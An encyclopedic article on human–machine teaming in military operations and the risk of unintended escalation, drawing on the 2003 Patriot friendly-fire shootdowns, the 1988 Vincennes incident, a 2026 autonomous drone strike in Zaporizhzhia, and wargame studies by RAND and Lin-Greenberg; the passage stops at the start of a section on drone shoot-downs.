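# Human–machine teaming in military operations and the risk of unpredicted escalation

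## What human–machine teaming and escalation mean

In human–machine teaming, people and machines share a military task, each doing part of the sensing, judging or acting. The machine may be an uncrewed aircraft, vessel or vehicle, or a computer program used in a headquarters. Armed forces have worked this way for decades, using autopilots and guns that aim themselves. The range of shared tasks has widened quickly since the early 2010s, as image recognition improved and drones became cheap.

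Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Governments often escalate on purpose. The worry with human–machine teams is that a dispute will grow without anyone choosing to enlarge it, for example because a ship's gun fires at the wrong aircraft or a staff acts on a bad recommendation. Judging how likely that is requires knowing what each person in the team knew and how long they had to act on it. Official definitions of teaming only partly help with either.

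### Who counts as a teammate

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note meant to guide planning up to 2035, describes a human–machine team as a fighting system that combines people, artificial intelligence (AI) and robots to outperform an opponent. The ministry reasons that machines can search and sort large amounts of structured data without tiring, while people cope better with ambiguity and with situations unlike those in the machine's training data. As an example, it cites a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and computers, which two amateurs running three computers won against grandmasters and more powerful machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed the win to the amateurs' skill at steering the programs.

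The chess example is out of date, because programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little to them. The ministry also limited its argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. War has fewer fixed rules than chess, and that is a better reason to keep people in the team than the 2005 example.

The ministry's lexicon has entries for "automated system" and "autonomous system" but not for "teaming". The ministry still uses the term broadly. It writes of AI-driven systems "both physical and virtual", and it expects software in headquarters to filter incoming information, alert commanders to emerging problems and model how an opponent might respond. In a UK government concept note of May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle apply the term directly to decisions a commander makes with the help of software.

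American usage has tended to be more literal. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023), a report for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Nurkin and Siegel observed that most people picture a person working with anything from one to several hundred robots. They urged the Pentagon to widen its definitions to include decision-support software, arguing that the great majority of interactions between people and AI involve programs with no physical form. They gave the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting and tagging objects in surveillance imagery so that analysts know where to look first. At least one service now uses the term for such software. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) applies it to software that helps officers direct an air battle.

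Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) divide the field differently in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group. They use "human–machine collaboration" for cognitive work, above all decision-making, and "human–machine teaming" for complex tasks in physical space. By these definitions, working with Maven is collaboration and working with a drone is teaming, although Kaushal and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced applications will contain elements of both.

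They also add a test that the broader accounts lack, which is whether a feedback loop between person and machine changes the behaviour of each. An operator's rules of engagement limit what a drone may do, and the drone's classification of a target can change what the operator does next. An artillery piece fails the test because the gunner can predict what it will do, and it produces no information or behaviour of its own for the gunner to take into account.

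NATO does not use these terms consistently. Its digital strategy (NATO, 2026) uses "human machine collaboration" for digital tools that help leaders and troops to decide, which fits the RUSI and SCSP vocabulary. Two months earlier, *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (JAPCC, 2025), from two NATO centres of excellence, the Joint Air Power Competence Centre and the alliance's command-and-control centre, had used "teaming" for much the same thing, treating intelligent systems in a headquarters as "cognitive teammates". The alliance is still at an early stage on uncrewed systems, and lists a shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems among the outcomes it hopes to achieve.

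The broad usage is more useful for studying escalation. A commander who orders a strike because a program ranked the target first shares the judgement with a machine, as does a pilot who sends a drone ahead. If only robots count as teammates, the commander's decision looks entirely human, and investigators may never ask what the program left off the list. The feedback test from RUSI and SCSP is still worth keeping because it distinguishes a team from a weapon that someone has merely switched on.

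### Three ways of dividing the work

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. Its radar detects approaching objects, its software determines whether they are threats, and in automatic mode it fires without waiting for human approval. The crew chooses whether to put the gun into automatic mode, and an operator can then order it to hold fire. Britain's defence ministry said in 2017 that it did not operate lethal autonomous weapons and had no plans to develop them, but accepted that Phalanx was "very highly automated".

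Teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft divide the work more evenly. Nurkin and Siegel describe the "loyal wingman" concept, in which one pilot directs a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The wingmen send back what they detect, and the pilot's aircraft adds what it detects. Software flies each wingman and can propose how to carry out a task. The pilot assigns the tasks and authorises the weapons, which the wingman then releases. Nurkin and Siegel counted active programmes of this kind in the United States, Australia, China, Russia, Britain, Turkey and India.

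The American version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The U.S. Air Force announced on 1 May 2025 that ground testing had begun and that it preferred Beale Air Force Base in California for a readiness unit. Two competing prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew later that year. The service had planned to decide on production during fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September.

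It is unclear how much attention the pilot can spare. The UK Ministry of Defence cites trials from 2016 in which operators kept up with four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds, but flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all their attention, and they ignored the other systems, intentionally or not. A fighter pilot under attack is similarly occupied. In other trials, operators controlled swarms of 80 or more drones, but only when the swarm appeared to them as a single object, which means that software was controlling the individual drones.

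The third arrangement is a staff using a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information, proposes targets or options, or drafts reports for a person who decides. The US Air Force experimented with this arrangement in 2025 with battle managers, the officers who match aircraft to tasks during an air battle. The software combines reports from radars and other units and suggests courses of action, the battle manager picks one, and pilots carry it out. The software controls no weapons, but it influences decisions through what it shows and omits. That influence is hard to see afterwards because the record contains a human order.

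### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually classify such arrangements by the person's role in the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves individual actions or can stop them. A battle manager choosing among suggested options is in the loop, as is a pilot who must release each of a wingman's weapons. An officer at the console while Phalanx runs in automatic mode is on the loop.

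These labels describe who has the authority to approve or stop an action, but not how long that person has to act. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. An operator who sees it at that range must notice the track, doubt the software's reading of it, check and intervene in that time. At three times the speed, the operator has about 17 seconds. The label "on the loop" fits both cases, but in the faster one the operator may not have time to use the veto.

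The UK Ministry of Defence gives another reason why time runs short. Automated systems tend to work well inside their design limits and fail abruptly outside them, so a person has to take over at the most stressful moment. That person has often spent hours monitoring a system that needed no intervention, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Skills also fade without practice. The ministry cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the crew took over but misunderstood what the aircraft was doing.

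The labels also leave out what the person knows. Walker and Smeddle point out that an overseer needs to understand how a machine reached its answer, but that even the designers of deep neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, often cannot explain it. They place human and machine decisions on a continuum, and list time, information, law, risk and trust among the factors that determine where a decision falls. The continuum is an improvement on three categories, but it still describes how the work is divided and gives little indication of how well the person does their part.

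A human in the loop can have less choice than the phrase suggests. The ministry warns against filtering information so tightly that the operator sees only one rational option, which produces "the illusion of a human made decision". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, adds to the problem. Researchers have tried to measure its strength in serving officers.

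When one operator supervises many machines, a drop in the machines' reliability quickly erodes the operator's trust in the whole system and adds to the workload, because the operator starts to check everything. The operator may then be too busy to intervene when intervention is most needed.

### Where teaming ends: Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians (a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties). *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the label "fully autonomous", which many outlets adopted. The details come from a New York Times investigation, which Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian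 AI-controlled drone* summarise.

The killing involved human decisions, because people chose the place and the category of target. They trained the software, apparently to recognise propane tanks, and launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones sent no radio signals and had no link to an operator, and in the last stretch of the flight the software chose which object to hit and when. The drone missed and struck a wall near people who were sheltering there.

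The evidence is fairly strong but one-sided, because it comes from Ukrainian officials, drone specialists and investigators who examined wreckage. They found video cameras but no antennas for remote control. They also recovered Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers whose unencrypted memory held terrain images and code listing the types of targets to attack. The Insider reports that these modules came from the wreckage of other Russian drones, so some of the evidence may be inferred from similar aircraft.

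Both armies had already been using machine vision for two years in what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. An operator finds and designates a specific target, and the software stays locked on for the final seconds if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times reported that nobody had designated a target at Zaporizhzhia.

By the RUSI and SCSP account, teaming stops here. Kaushal and colleagues describe full autonomy as a system making decisions with no human intervention beyond design and initiation, which closely matches the drone's flight. Once the drone was in the air, no information could travel back to its operators, so it could not influence what they did, and they could not change what it did. Phalanx also selects its own targets, but it remains part of a team because an operator watches the display and can order it to hold fire. Without that operator, or with too few seconds for the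 operator to act, Phalanx differs little from the drone.

Legal definitions use a different test. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will fall. US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and the approvals they need, has nearly the same wording. Under these definitions, a gun in automatic mode can count as autonomous even with a supervisor beside it. The British lexicon's definition is much narrower, requiring a machine that understands "higher-level intent and direction". A drone trained to find propane tanks hardly meets that description, but it does not fit comfortably under the lexicon's "automated system" either, because that entry requires predefined rules and predictable output.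 Governments can therefore agree on how a weapon works and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

### Escalation and thresholds

Violence rises and falls in every conflict, and most of these changes have no wider effect. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, therefore ties escalation to thresholds. A threshold is a point beyond which a side considers itself in a different kind of conflict. Some thresholds are public, such as a border or the first use of a nuclear weapon. Others exist only in the minds of one side's leaders, and the opponent may learn of them by crossing them.

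An act can escalate a conflict vertically, horizontally, or both. Vertical escalation raises the intensity of the conflict, for example when one side starts using heavier weapons or strikes a type of target it had previously spared. Horizontal escalation widens its scope by spreading it to new territory or drawing in another state.

Uncrewed systems make escalation thresholds harder to locate. In December 2016 the Chinese navy pulled a US underwater drone out of the sea and kept it for five days. The UK Ministry of Defence thought it likely that the unsettled legal status of such craft led China to treat the drone differently from a crewed warship. This is a plausible inference about Chinese motives. If it is right, the absence of a crew made the seizure easier for China to carry out and for Washington to tolerate.

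Kaushal and colleagues forecast the same opposing effects on escalation in larger wars. In a limited war between forces that both rely on machines, governments might negotiate after losing many machines and few people. But if a small group of operators becomes the most important part of the force, and the enemy cannot reach them on the battlefield, it may attack them elsewhere. Kaushal and colleagues cite the 1991 Iraqi missile strike on a US barracks in Saudi Arabia as a precedent.

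Deliberate escalation, the familiar kind, occurs when a government knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or show resolve. Machines can affect this decision too. The British ministry expects that once both sides have fast automated systems, the side that acts first will benefit greatly, which would give a cautious government a reason to strike early.

Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in command intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act that crosses the other side's threshold without the actor realising it. The idea owes much to Barry Posen, an American political scientist, whose *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) concerned a possible war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet Union. NATO commanders might attack air defences and submarines for conventional reasons. Soviet leaders, seeing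 their nuclear forces lose protection, could conclude that a campaign against those forces had begun. Posen stressed that war would make this misreading more likely by degrading the information each side needs to correct it. Morgan and colleagues apply the term to thresholds of any kind, nuclear or not.

A hypothetical encounter illustrates both human–machine teaming and escalation. A frigate is escorting tankers past the coast of a rival state during a tense dispute in which nobody has fired. It carries an automatic anti-missile gun and works with three uncrewed boats that listen for submarines. A rival helicopter flies out of a squall, low and fast. The gun's software classifies it as a missile and opens fire while the supervising officer is still reading the display, and four people die. If the rival state responds by attacking the frigate, the escalation is accidental.

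Now suppose the helicopter never comes. A decision-support program on the frigate recommends moving one of the boats east, where sonar coverage is thin, and the captain approves the move to protect the tankers. The rival's nuclear-armed submarines leave port through those waters. The rival's leaders think the boat is starting to hunt the submarines, so they sink it and send the submarines to sea on alert. This escalation is inadvertent. Every machine worked as designed and the captain was in the loop, but the captain did not know that the move would cross one of the rival's thresholds.

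Machines also make these types harder to tell apart. The frigate's captain intended to put the gun into automatic mode, so one could call the helicopter's destruction an intended act with an unforeseen result. Nobody intended that particular shot, so "accidental" fits as well. Grouping accidental and inadvertent escalation as unpredicted escalation avoids having to classify each case. The remedies still differ, since better recognition software or a slower firing mode might have saved the helicopter but would not have helped the captain learn about the submarines.

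## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews twice in two weeks made a mistake similar to the one in the invented example of the frigate and its helicopter, against aircraft from their own side. The crews were operating Patriot, a ground-based system that links a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery. Because everyone involved belonged to one coalition, investigators could examine wreckage and question witnesses on both sides of each incident, which is seldom possible when the victim belongs to a rival state.

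The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries, mainly to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and the missiles caused no coalition deaths or damage. Any proposal to slow the system down needs to take this record into account.

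### From detection to launch

An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the software starts to follow it as a "track". The software compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria and shows the crew a symbol for the matching type of object, such as an anti-radiation missile. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A missing reply does not prove that the object is hostile, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

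Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, describes its two firing modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the operator is "in the loop" and must act for the system to fire, while in automatic mode the operator is "on the loop" and the system fires unless the operator intervenes. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a needless shot mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, and Hawley's early studies supported that caution. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to direct every step. Hawley writes that after Patriot's apparent success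 against the Scuds, the Army trusted the automatic mode too much.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second was descending through about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery crew's radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. With about one minute to decide, they sent an IFF query, got no answer and fired.

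The first error was in classification, although the software worked as designed. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Identification then failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed, and the cockpit gave no warning of such a failure. The battery could have queried the aircraft with an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly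 Fire Prevention*, concluded that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

The decision then rested on the crew's judgement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real, and nothing on the display showed whether it was. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that they had obeyed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

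### The American F-16

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. According to the Defense Science Board's one-sentence account, the pilot thought the battery was an enemy one. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that the missile destroyed the battery. However, a pilot he quotes mentions the loss of one radar, and Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also refers to a radar.

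The radar was tracking a friendly aircraft as a possible target, and the pilot mistook the friendly radar for a hostile one. According to the pilot whom Ding quotes, aircrews did not know where the Patriots were and the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis". A pilot over enemy territory has good reason to expect a missile after a radar lock. The decision to shoot was entirely human, but it was a response to a machine's action, and the pilot had seconds to work out whether anyone had intended that action.

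### The Navy F/A-18

In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, a Patriot killed him near Karbala as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley explains, commanders ordered launchers to standby because they wanted a second look before each shot. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready status.

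The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes that second look. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command centre, which designated it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was the missile's target. Although there was no missile, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's summary.

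Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Ding describes a more specific fault, in which several Patriot radars operating close together produced false missile tracks while following the same aircraft. If that happened at Karbala, the second battery did not independently confirm the track, because the presence of two radars helped cause it. Central Command gave no explanation in its summary.

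Accounts of the launch also differ. The Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles fired. According to Hawley, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. The interceptor then searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

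By this account, the safeguard failed because it depended on one officer remembering, under pressure, what "ready" would do in the current mode. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, and a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why rare errors produced so many of the launches

The Defense Science Board reported 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by single aircraft) in 30 days and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though these figures work out to about 4,560 to 1. The sortie figure is plausible, since it averages about 1,370 a day and UPI reported more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq daily.

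These numbers give the base rate, which is the share of all the objects examined that were missiles. Suppose the software catches every real missile and misreads only 0.1% of friendly flights as missiles. Over the whole month, it would produce 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so an alarm would have an 18% chance of being real. That is 4.6 false alarms for every true one, or four at the Board's rounded ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to one missile.

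| Friendly flights misread as missiles | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4.1 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 96% |

The rates in the table are illustrative, because the Board gave no error rate. It noted that Patriot batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, which is what 60 batteries and 41,000 flights would give if every battery could see every flight. There were therefore many chances for error on each flight.

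As a rough check on the example, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, which is about a twentieth of the example's 0.1%. Even so, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft (Ding counts three of twelve because he includes the F-16). There were probably more than two false alarms, since crews may have dismissed some without firing.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and symbols in that category were even less likely to represent real threats. All nine hostile missiles were ballistic, and the Board's summary mentions no real anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation missile symbol on a Patriot display was false.

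The Patriot crew had trained for heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms are real and hesitating is more dangerous than firing by mistake. In a tense period before a war, hostile missiles are rarer than they were over Iraq, so a crew that trusts its alarms is more likely to be wrong.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian gunboats. An Iranian airliner took off and climbed towards the Gulf. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

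The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's automated air-defence system. The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including altitudes showing that the aircraft was climbing. The crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but Ding's account supports only the claim about altitude.

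The display gave altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times during combat. Some investigators think the crew mistook shrinking range figures for shrinking altitude. Another reconstruction attributes the error to the track number, the label the system gives each object. Aegis may have switched the airliner to a new number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have heard about an aircraft that really was descending.

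The crew's expectations may also have contributed. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Official inquiries concluded that the crew had fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. The two explanations are compatible, because people rely more on their expectations when a display is ambiguous.

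Iran rejected the explanation that the shootdown was a mistake and called it deliberate. It took the matter to the UN Security Council and, in 1989, to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled the case in 1996. The evidence of confusion was in the ship's recordings and the crew's memories, while Tehran could see that one of the world's most advanced warships had entered Iranian waters and shot down a climbing airliner. The ship's sophistication probably made an accident harder to believe.

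The US shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 did not widen the Iran–Iraq War. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire about two weeks later, after heavy losses on land, and how far the shootdown influenced that decision remains disputed. Kahn and colleagues point to tension between Iran and the United States that continues today. A more confident government, or one with less to lose, could have retaliated for what it took to be a deliberate killing. Britain had no reason to suspect that the Patriot battery had shot down its Tornado deliberately, and British investigators worked alongside the Americans.

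### What changed after 2003

In the first change after White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, abruptly barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get authorisation, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the coalition never learned how much harm the restriction could have done. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

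The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF mode, improving the links between air-defence systems, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control. It was puzzled that IFF had never been robustly fixed, even though many exercises had shown that it performed poorly. The British side ordered a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

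The Army upgraded software, adjusted displays and added oversight to its firing decisions. It included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews how to question a classification. Hawley thought the most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong. But training did not become much longer, and the Army still reassigned operators before they became experts. Similar errors continued in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the test script.

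### Training, command culture or design

Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argue that an organisation can build automation bias into its routines. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis make a useful comparison because both can leave identification to a person, do it automatically, or fire unless a person intervenes. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and crews trained largely through rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person accepted the machine's mistake and approved the launch. The Navy, by contrast, assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do it alone, and taught them that the equipment could fail.

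The Navy's approach also had risks, as when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded accurate data. Kahn and colleagues accept this and conclude that neither approach removes the danger.

The evidence for the Navy's culture is weaker than it looks. The quoted manual dates from 1991, after the 1988 shootdown, and may reflect lessons learned from it. It also requires crews to assume that a contact is an enemy when time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. A Navy crew following that instruction would probably have fired on the Tornado too.

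Ding objects that both services gave their crews systems that made failure likely. Developers fixed the requirements early and consulted operators late, when changes had become too expensive. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis, argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of rising or falling altitude. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operator training. Ding doubts that more experienced Patriot crews would have done much better, given how little time and information they had. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the same view of current AI weapons, arguing that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service.

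Ding's case also has gaps. Jaffe conceded that his managers had some sound reasons for refusing, including crowded displays and a radar beam that could have made the indicator unreliable. Ding's example of better practice is planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. A mistake in that software might have stranded an aircraft, but it could not have caused a shootdown.

The British inquiry's list of eight contributory factors is the best evidence for weighing the two positions. One factor is the software's classification criteria, another is the aircraft's faulty transponder, and only one concerns the crew's training and firing doctrine. Most of the others, such as the missing codes, the isolated battery and the flight routes drawn without regard to Patriot positions, were organisational failures that better software or a more sceptical crew could only partly have offset. The list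 supports Kahn and colleagues on the importance of organisations more than it supports the idea that the operators' attitude to the machine was decisive.

Hawley blames both training and design, and doubts how much supervision can achieve. The general who asked him to investigate described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A rule similar to the Pentagon's current directive on autonomy required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot. In Hawley's experience, officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy it.

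## Wargames and shoot-downs with uncrewed forces

The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 and Iran Air 655 all had people aboard. If they had been drones, nobody would have died, and the governments concerned would have had less reason for anger. Some researchers therefore expect uncrewed forces to calm a crisis, while others expect machines to act faster than their commanders can follow and draw people into a fight nobody chose. Wargames, in which players make decisions in an invented conflict, provide some support for both expectations. A few real shoot-downs provide a further check.

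### RAND's East Asian game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, draws on a wargame set in a future East Asia. China dominates the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. Every side has AI and autonomous systems. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the question behind the game was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if people make decisions at machine speed.

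The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to signal resolve. As in older theories of deterrence, a government that lets software decide when to fire makes its threat more believable because it leaves itself less chance to back down. It also gives up the pause in which a person might notice a mistake. In 2003, Patriot commanders instead limited automatic firing by putting their launchers on standby. Autonomy settings are also difficult to use as a signal, because a rival cannot see them as easily as a warship changing course.

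People were killed in the game, though Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other while nobody cared. The first deaths "really raised the temperature", Wong said, and play changed afterwards. She said the machines also escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. Wong and colleagues attribute inadvertent escalation in the game to the speed of the autonomous systems, though some of it may be accidental rather than inadvertent as those terms are used here.

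They also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. A rival that pulls its ships back a few miles may be offering a pause or regrouping. A person can weigh the move against what the rival's diplomats said that morning, while software built to find attacks may register only the ships' new positions. Deterrence used to require people to understand each other, but when both sides use autonomous systems, people also have to anticipate what machines will do, and machines have to interpret both people and other machines.

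The team concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that allies and rivals may not see the replacement of crewed systems as a weaker commitment. These conclusions are in some tension. The first is easier to explain, because an attacker who has to kill American crews to reach an ally can expect an American response, but can be less sure of one if it only has to destroy drones.

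RAND describes the work as exploratory, and a single game is weak evidence. No parallel group played the same crisis with only crewed forces, so the escalation might have come from machine speed or from the scenario and the particular players. The autonomous systems were also imaginary, and their behaviour reflected what the people running the game thought such systems would do. Wong defends gaming without claiming that it predicts events. She cites the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people, however intelligent, cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Her game identified a possibility but did not show how likely it is.

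### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), included the missing comparison in his games. In autumn 2017 he recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a shoot-down (Lin-Greenberg 2022, *Wargame of Drones*).

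In the scenario, the United States was helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian surface-to-air missile destroyed an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage fell on the Katunian side. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty and that its crew of four had died. Everything else was the same.

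All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher alert level or a show of force. One drone team would have recovered or destroyed the wreckage, but only "if easy". Two of the crewed-aircraft teams would have sent troops into Katunia to retrieve the crew's remains.

Lin-Greenberg cautions that seven games are too few for statistical inference about military planners in general. Still, luck is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of all three being in the crewed games is 1 in 35.

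The discussions help to explain the split. Players who lost a drone made jokes ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". Players who lost a crew spoke with more anger, and an Army colonel said "the gloves are off". Most of the talk in both sets of games, however, was about how to prevent the next attack and avoid starting a war. Lin-Greenberg had predicted that the drone teams would say little about looking weak, but they worried about it more than he expected. They wanted to respond, but thought a response short of force would be enough.

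The crewed-aircraft teams also showed some restraint. One argued at length before choosing to strike a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another chose to hit military hangars because few people were likely to be inside. Real governments have sometimes done less. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack. Lin-Greenberg accepts that players may be bolder than they would be in office because they face no real consequences for a bad decision. That would affect both sets of teams, so the difference between them is more informative than the fact that all three crewed-aircraft teams chose to strike.

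He then gave 158 American officers a similar scenario and five possible responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was captured or rescued. An attack on a person therefore seems to matter to officers even if the person survives.

The Predator in Lin-Greenberg's games was unarmed and remotely piloted, and its only role was to be shot down. The machines in RAND's game acted on their own and shaped the events that followed. Lin-Greenberg's games also ended after one decision, whereas RAND's players had to deal with the consequences of theirs. In both studies, restraint gave way when people died. Neither shows whether a clash that begins between machines will remain between machines.

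### More flights, more shoot-downs, milder replies

A common path to escalation has three steps: a government sends an aircraft into a contested area, a rival shoots it down, and the government retaliates. Using an uncrewed aircraft makes retaliation less likely, but it makes the flight and the shoot-down more likely.

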